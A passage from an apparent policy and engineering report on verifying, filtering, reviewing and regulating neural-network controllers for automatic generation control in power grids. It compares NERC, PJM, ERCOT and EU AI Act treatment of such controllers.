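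The largest power system examples concern dispatch. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks to choose operating points for grids of 57 to 793 buses. The networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, far smaller than a decision transformer. Penalising the guaranteed worst case during training cut the largest possible breach of generator power limits by at least 55 percent in the networks that predict generator settings.

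They describe all operating limits as verified, meaning that they calculated a ceiling on each violation, but not every ceiling was zero. For those networks, the ceiling on generator voltage violations reached 0.1 per unit in some grids, which is the full width of the 0.95 to 1.05 per unit band that Shamseldein's safety check allows. The ceilings were also higher than the worst violations among 5,000 test cases. Part of the difference may be worse violations that the test cases missed, and part may be overestimation in the calculation.

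Proving that a controller keeps a grid stable is harder than checking a dispatch network, which makes one decision at a time, because the verification tool must track how each command changes the next readings. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) proves stability for an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system with known equations. The proofs exclude a small zone around the resting point, where the Lyapunov function falls too slowly for a reliable numerical check. AGC spends most of its time near zero error, so a similar exclusion would leave much of its ordinary operation unverified, although a proof could still show that the system returns to that zone.

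The number of variables is a bigger obstacle. Cutting each variable's range into ten slices gives 100 boxes for two variables and 10^20 for twenty, which is roughly the number of variables in the simplest model of a ten-generator grid. Good tools avoid checking every box, but researchers still resort to partial proofs. *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) combines a verified core region with a surrounding region where simulations show only that stability is probable. In *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), one step called verification draws samples and looks for counterexamples. Finding none is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out a rare failure as a proof would.

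Every proof about the grid also depends on the accuracy of its model. Li and colleagues include a theorem showing that the system stays within a safe region for any disturbance up to a chosen size. If an engineer had based that size on PJM's earlier data centre losses, the theorem would not have covered the larger loss in July 2026.

### Limiting the commands during operation

With a runtime safety filter, reviewers don't need to understand the network. The filter is a simple program between the learned controller and the plants that limits each command or replaces it with one from a conventional controller. A reviewer can read the filter line by line, and retraining the network doesn't change it.

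Shamseldein's filter first clips changes in output to 300 MW per 0.1 second. It then checks voltages and uses sensitivity factors to predict the flow on each line:

new flow = measured flow + sensitivity × change in generation

If a line carries 590 MW against a limit of 600 MW and its sensitivity to a plant is 0.3, a 100 MW increase at that plant would raise the flow to 620 MW, and the filter would reject the command. The second stage treats the whole grid as one machine and forecasts frequency for one second. It rejects any command that would lower frequency to 59.4 Hz, where automatic load shedding starts, or change it faster than 0.5 Hz per second.

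These limits are simple enough to review, but not necessarily adequate. The first allows a ramp of 300 MW in a tenth of a second, far faster than conventional plants can manage, so it hardly restrains them. The one-machine forecast can't detect power swings between regions, as Shamseldein acknowledges, and the learned controller damped those swings less well than the PID controller. The forecast also covers only one second, so it can't detect an area that stays 70 MW short for an hour.

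A filter for balancing would need slower rules. For the area with B = −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, it could block any command that lowers generation while ACE is more than halfway to the low BAAL. At 59.96 Hz the low BAAL is −73 MW, so the rule would apply once ACE falls below about −37 MW. The filter could also switch control to the conventional loop whenever readings are missing or frozen, or after ACE has been beyond the BAAL for ten minutes. The ten-minute limit would prevent a network from delaying its correction until the thirtieth minute.

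A handover sends the plants a sudden jump if the two controllers hold different corrections at that moment. Rapid switching can also cause swings, even when both controllers are stable. The engineers therefore have to test the network, filter and fallback together.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that explanations added afterwards can't be completely faithful to an opaque model, because a completely faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Where the data consist of meaningful, well-structured quantities, Rudin expects interpretable models to be about as accurate as opaque ones.

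In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) draws on medical practice to argue for judging an opaque system by its carefully tested accuracy in its intended use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and plausible theories have often led them to treatments that failed.

Ordinary balancing fits Rudin's description well, because ACE and frequency are meaningful quantities and a readable rule already works. In Zhou's simulations, a PI controller performed nearly as well as the learned controllers under normal conditions, but not when the grid's natural response varied. Cui's constrained network is learned but still readable, because an engineer can plot its whole behaviour as a curve. A controller that must also respect limits on hundreds of lines is harder to make readable, though an optimisation with explicit constraints might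 be enough even there.

AGC also suits London's approach better than medicine does because a poor command shows up in ACE within minutes, while a patient's outcome may take years. But medicine is a poor comparison for failures that spread. A drug usually harms patients one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a flaw in a shared controller could affect many areas before anyone has learned from the first case.

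Rudin's argument is stronger for those rare, shared failures, but readability doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the fault either. Programmers wrote the XA/21 alarm software by hand, and its bug still went unnoticed until the 2003 blackout. A proof about the controller's response to large errors, or a filter that limits its commands, would address the danger more directly than a general requirement that someone be able to explain the controller.

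### What review costs

Few people know power system control, machine learning and formal proof well enough to judge work in all three. An auditor who can recompute a CPS1 score from stored readings may not be able to tell whether a stability theorem applies to the area's grid. A regulator could hire outside experts, but some of them would also work for the vendors.

Vendors limit what they show to protect trade secrets. Unlike replay and simulation, the verification tools described above require the controller's weights. A vendor could run the verification on its own premises in front of an inspector, or give the weights to a laboratory bound to secrecy. The inspector would still have to confirm that the authority installed the version that was verified.

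Review also takes time. If a review of a learned controller took as long as the 180 days' notice that MRO recommends for a new energy management system, an authority that retrains every three months would have two newer versions by the end. The amount of work to repeat depends on the kind of review:

| Object of the review | Work after retraining |
|---|---|
| Code and settings | Only the parts that changed |
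| Explanations of decisions | All of it |
| Stability built into the structure | A quick check that the new weights keep the structure |
| Verified limits on the output | The whole computation, which may now end in "unknown" |
| Training data | Whatever the developers added or removed |
| Runtime safety filter | None for the filter itself, but new tests of how often it steps in |

Certifying a controller can also give operators false assurance. They may watch it less closely, even if the certificate covers only a four-variable model or a set of random samples. A certificate should list the software version, the range of inputs, the grid model and the largest disturbance that the proof covers. Operators can then tell when the grid has moved outside those limits and hand control back to the conventional loop.

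## What have regulators and grid operators said about AI in real-time control?

NERC has named the task AGC performs as a possible use of AI, but no NERC or FERC statement from 2025 or 2026 appears to address a learned AGC controller. PJM and ERCOT have described using AI, or planning to use it, mostly for forecasting, finding errors and advising people. The European Union regulates high-risk AI in electricity supply, but the law may not cover AGC.

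### NERC and FERC

In April 2024, NERC responded to a US Department of Energy request for views on how AI could improve the grid. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* lists possible uses, including "load frequency control" (another name for the work AGC does), voltage control, dispatch, restoring power after an outage, and forecasting demand and renewable output.

The mention of frequency control carries little weight. NERC called the list a preliminary view based on public information. The list's footnote cites a 2016 slide deck and says NERC also looked at some AI-generated information. NERC gave no example of a learned AGC controller and didn't discuss what evidence an authority should have before letting one adjust power plants' output. NERC's comments are mainly about benefits, and the risks it mentions are growing electricity demand and cybersecurity threats.

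NERC suggested that AI could adapt the settings of protective equipment, which people now change manually, and that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. This would help with the shortage of skilled staff, but senior operators are also the people most likely to notice when a tool is wrong.

NERC also thought it might use AI in its own work, to check day-to-day compliance and flag possible violations for staff to review. More than 1,800 companies keep evidence of compliance with over 100 standards. For the balancing standards, an ordinary program could do much of this work. It could run the monthly checks suggested earlier if NERC collected the readings more often than it audits.

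In November 2024 NERC followed the comments with a white paper on AI in real-time operations. Neither document is binding, since only standards approved by FERC create enforceable duties in the United States. NERC's guidelines aren't binding either. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains that NERC strongly encourages companies to review its guideline on large loads but can't require them to follow it.

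Since then, both bodies have dealt with AI mainly as a source of electricity demand. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC to write mandatory standards for data centres and other computational loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC and PJM each sent FERC proposals on such loads in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC also holds a conference on software for electricity markets and planning, whose agenda opens with a session of more than three hours on technologies for getting more out of the existing grid (FERC, 2026, *Increasing Market and Planning Efficiency through Improved Software*).

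### What PJM tried and gave up

Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, give an unusually frank account of failed projects. PJM set up a machine learning team in 2019, staffed by volunteers who kept their regular jobs. One of the team's models forecast net interchange, the total flow across PJM's borders, and did very well on some of them. PJM planned to put the model into service but ended the project because nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it.

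Other projects produced results that operators couldn't use. A program that looked for anomalies in demand could show a storm moving across the region, but not how to respond to it. Another program used outage tickets to predict when new transmission equipment would be switched on. Each company's tickets had to be prepared differently, and PJM decided to leave the job to people.

The case closest to real-time control concerned manual load shedding, which PJM had to order during a storm in 2022 in an area with 16 transmission outages. PJM's tools were designed for one problem at a time. PJM researchers developed a method that calculates how much demand to disconnect and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to switch off. Their tests succeeded, but an internal discussion suggested that an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a transmission owner.

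Walter and colleagues defend human oversight by arguing that the grid can enter situations that were not in a model's training data. They also warn that a model can get worse gradually as conditions move away from that data. In spring 2020, for example, pandemic restrictions cut PJM's weekday peak demand by an average of 10.4 percent. Staff can find it hard to tell when a model has degraded enough that they should retrain it or go back to the old system.

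The twelve-month CPS1 score would respond slowly if a learned controller's performance declined. If the monthly score fell from 160 to 120 percent, the twelve-month score would fall by only about 3 percentage points in the first month. A balancing authority that uses a learned controller should therefore watch the monthly score too.

They are less precise about explanation, writing that AI outputs are hard to explain because no discrete code produces deterministic results. But a neural network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can replay its decisions even without being able to read the reasons for them.

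### What ERCOT plans

ERCOT gives a similar reason for slow adoption in its 2025 paper on machine learning. It says power system experts hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand, especially where reliability is at stake. ERCOT hopes explanation tools will help. One tool estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and another finds what change in the inputs would have led to a different prediction. These tools have the limits described in the previous section, and a good explanation of a past command doesn't guarantee that future commands will be good.

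Because any single model may be wrong, ERCOT averages the results of seven models in its battery and demand forecasts, and uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Averaging makes sense for a forecast but is riskier for a controller. If one model's output is 100 MW more and another's is 100 MW less, the average is no action, which may be wrong whichever model is right.

Several of the future uses of AI that ERCOT lists would support AGC without replacing it. Machine learning could flag readings that don't match their source's normal pattern, trace where an oscillation began, or improve forecasts of the grid's inertia. Better detection of faulty readings would also make the balancing scores more reliable. ERCOT's ideas for large language models, AI systems that work with text, are more ambitious. It thinks they could recommend actions such as load shedding in an emergency,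 though operators would still make the decision.

ERCOT also lists practical obstacles. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, few of its staff know machine learning, and models need continuous tuning as the grid changes. NERC's security standards limit ERCOT's use of cloud computing, and ERCOT thinks NERC may have to revise some definitions before critical systems can run in the cloud. NERC's balancing standards, however, do not restrict how a learned program makes decisions.

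### Oversight every four seconds

PJM's requirement that an operator verify a load-shedding plan can't be applied directly to AGC, because a controller that updates every four seconds makes 21,600 corrections a day and nobody can check each one before it takes effect. Human oversight of AGC has to mean setting limits beforehand, watching the results and being able to switch back to the old controller.

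The last two depend on someone noticing a problem. Public Service Company of Colorado ran AGC in the wrong mode for 46 hours before operators noticed, even though the system was conventional and its staff understood the mode. Automatic limits and an automatic return to the conventional loop would be more dependable than a general duty to supervise.

A learned program could also act less often, for example by proposing new gains for a PI controller once a day or new participation factors for the plants every hour. An engineer would have time to test each proposal, and the familiar PI rule would still send the commands. This is less flexible than a fully learned controller, but much closer to what PJM and ERCOT say they are willing to do.

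Federal research bodies have addressed the risks in more general terms. Stolworthy's *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Electric Grid Operations* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) warns that AI brings new dangers as it moves closer to operational decisions, including more openings for attackers, corrupted models and problems in how people and automation interact. It proposes planning deployment around the consequences of failure. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, stresses understanding the system's current performance in depth and respecting specialist knowledge. In October 2026 the National Academies held a workshop on integrating AI safely with existing parts of the electricity system. Its programme, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), covers topics from existing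 machine learning algorithms to AI agents.

### The European approach

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Such a system is legal, but it must meet certain requirements before it goes into service. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its design and training data, build in automatic logs, and make it possible for people to oversee and stop it.

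The original deadline for these duties was 2 August 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety laws. AGC is software for operating infrastructure, so if it is high-risk at all, the December 2027 date applies.

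Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly, according to another law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. An operator could therefore install a learned controller in November 2027 and avoid the duties for years, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

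The Act applies only to AI, and its recitals exclude software that follows rules written solely by people. These duties would therefore not apply to a conventional PI loop, even if it did the same job as a neural network, whereas NERC's balancing standards treat the two alike.

### Is AGC a safety component?

The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald lists three conditions that must all hold: the AI is intended as a safety component, it serves the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user is an organisation that the government has designated as a critical entity. In Europe, transmission system operators run AGC, and a national operator would very likely be a critical entity. AGC also clearly serves the operation of electricity supply, so the classification depends on whether the AI is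 intended as a safety component.

The draft defines a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The definition covers systems that control or limit possible harm, or detect situations that could directly lead to it, but not systems that only improve performance, efficiency or cost.

There is a good case that ordinary AGC falls outside this definition. Its purpose is to balance supply and demand, while separate equipment disconnects faulty lines and sheds load if frequency falls too far. The Act's recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function", like a fire alarm in a data centre, whereas AGC is part of how the grid functions from minute to minute. The draft also excludes a program that optimises the grid by forecasting demand, as long as other systems handle the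 core safety functions.

Two of the draft's examples, however, suggest that AI used for AGC would be high-risk. The first is a high-risk system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as grid stability. It would be odd to regulate a program that monitors stability more strictly than one that moves hundreds of megawatts to maintain it. In the second example, an AI system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights is high-risk, but one that only offers insights about traffic flow is not. AGC resembles the system that adjusts the lights because it acts on what it measures.

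The traffic-light comparison is the strongest argument for including AGC, but it isn't decisive. A wrong green light can cause a crash within seconds, while a wrong AGC command usually hurts people only if governors, other areas, operators and load shedding all fail to contain it. Ordinary AGC is therefore probably not a safety component under the draft, though a regulator could reasonably disagree.

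The answer also depends on what the controller is for. The East China controller described earlier was designed both to correct imbalances and to keep lines from overloading, which brings it closer to limiting physical harm. A vendor who sold a controller as protection against blackouts would find it hard to argue that it had no safety function. Splitting the product into a balancing network and a protective one wouldn't help, because under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI systems that work together for a high-risk purpose count as one system.

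Putting an operator in charge doesn't change a system's high-risk classification, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with that status. The provider can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but a controller that directly protects the grid would be unlikely to qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are not final. Their general part states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the EU's AI Act with authority.

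### One change of algorithm under both systems

Suppose an American balancing authority and a European transmission operator each replace their PI rule with a neural network on 1 March 2028, leaving their energy management systems and operators' screens unchanged. The European operator's network would count as high-risk.

| Stage | American balancing authority | European operator and its vendor |
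|---|---|---|
| Approval of the algorithm | None | None by a regulator; the provider assesses conformity itself |
| Filing before the change | A certification form to the regional entity, if the change materially affects operators' tools or functionality | An entry in a national register |
| Timing | MRO recommends contact at least 180 days ahead, here by 3 September 2027 | Before the network goes into service |
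| Records of the change | Approval and security checks under CIP-010-4 | Risk management, technical documentation, training data records and a declaration of conformity |
| Records of operation | Readings behind ACE, CPS1 and the BAAL for the current year and the three before it | Automatic logs, for at least six months |

An American balancing authority that adopts a new algorithm but keeps the same screens probably wouldn't need to file the certification form, so it might not notify a regulator of the change.

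Its first CPS1 score after the change will cover April 2027 to March 2028, and the old controller will have been running for eleven of those twelve months. The score won't be based on the new controller alone until the end of February 2029. The BAAL, however, applies from the new controller's first minute of operation.

The European operator's vendor has far more to prepare, but less of it goes to a regulator than the term "high-risk" might suggest. For critical infrastructure, the Act lets the provider check its own system without an outside examiner. Coglianese and Lazer would mostly class this as management-based regulation, and its quality depends on how well the provider does the work and whether an authority ever asks for the documents. A separate EU regulation also requires European operators to meet measured targets for frequency and control error, so the AI Act would add to outcome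 standards rather than replace them.

If the European network is not high-risk, none of the entries in the table's last column apply. Whether AGC is classified as high-risk therefore matters more to the vendor than the details of the duties.

The North American and EU rules also assign responsibility differently. In North America, the balancing authority is responsible, whoever wrote the software. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider, while the operator has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and retain the logs it controls. An operator that develops such a system for its own use has both sets of duties.

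Retraining widens the gap between American and European oversight. The cybersecurity consultancy Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that when a vendor updates its model, an AI tool may start to behave differently even though the CIP-010 baseline, the recorded configuration of a computer, stays the same. If the network's weights are in a data file, the installed program might keep the same version number while its commands change. The American authority's change process could then miss the update. Europe's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, but it exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider planned those changes in advance and described them in the original documentation. A vendor that retrains every three months would have a strong reason to describe its planned changes broadly.

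Both systems could also fail to cover a serious mistake. If the new network left its area 810 MW short for 29 minutes, the American authority would not violate the BAAL. A European provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, but a shortage that ended without damage would probably not qualify.
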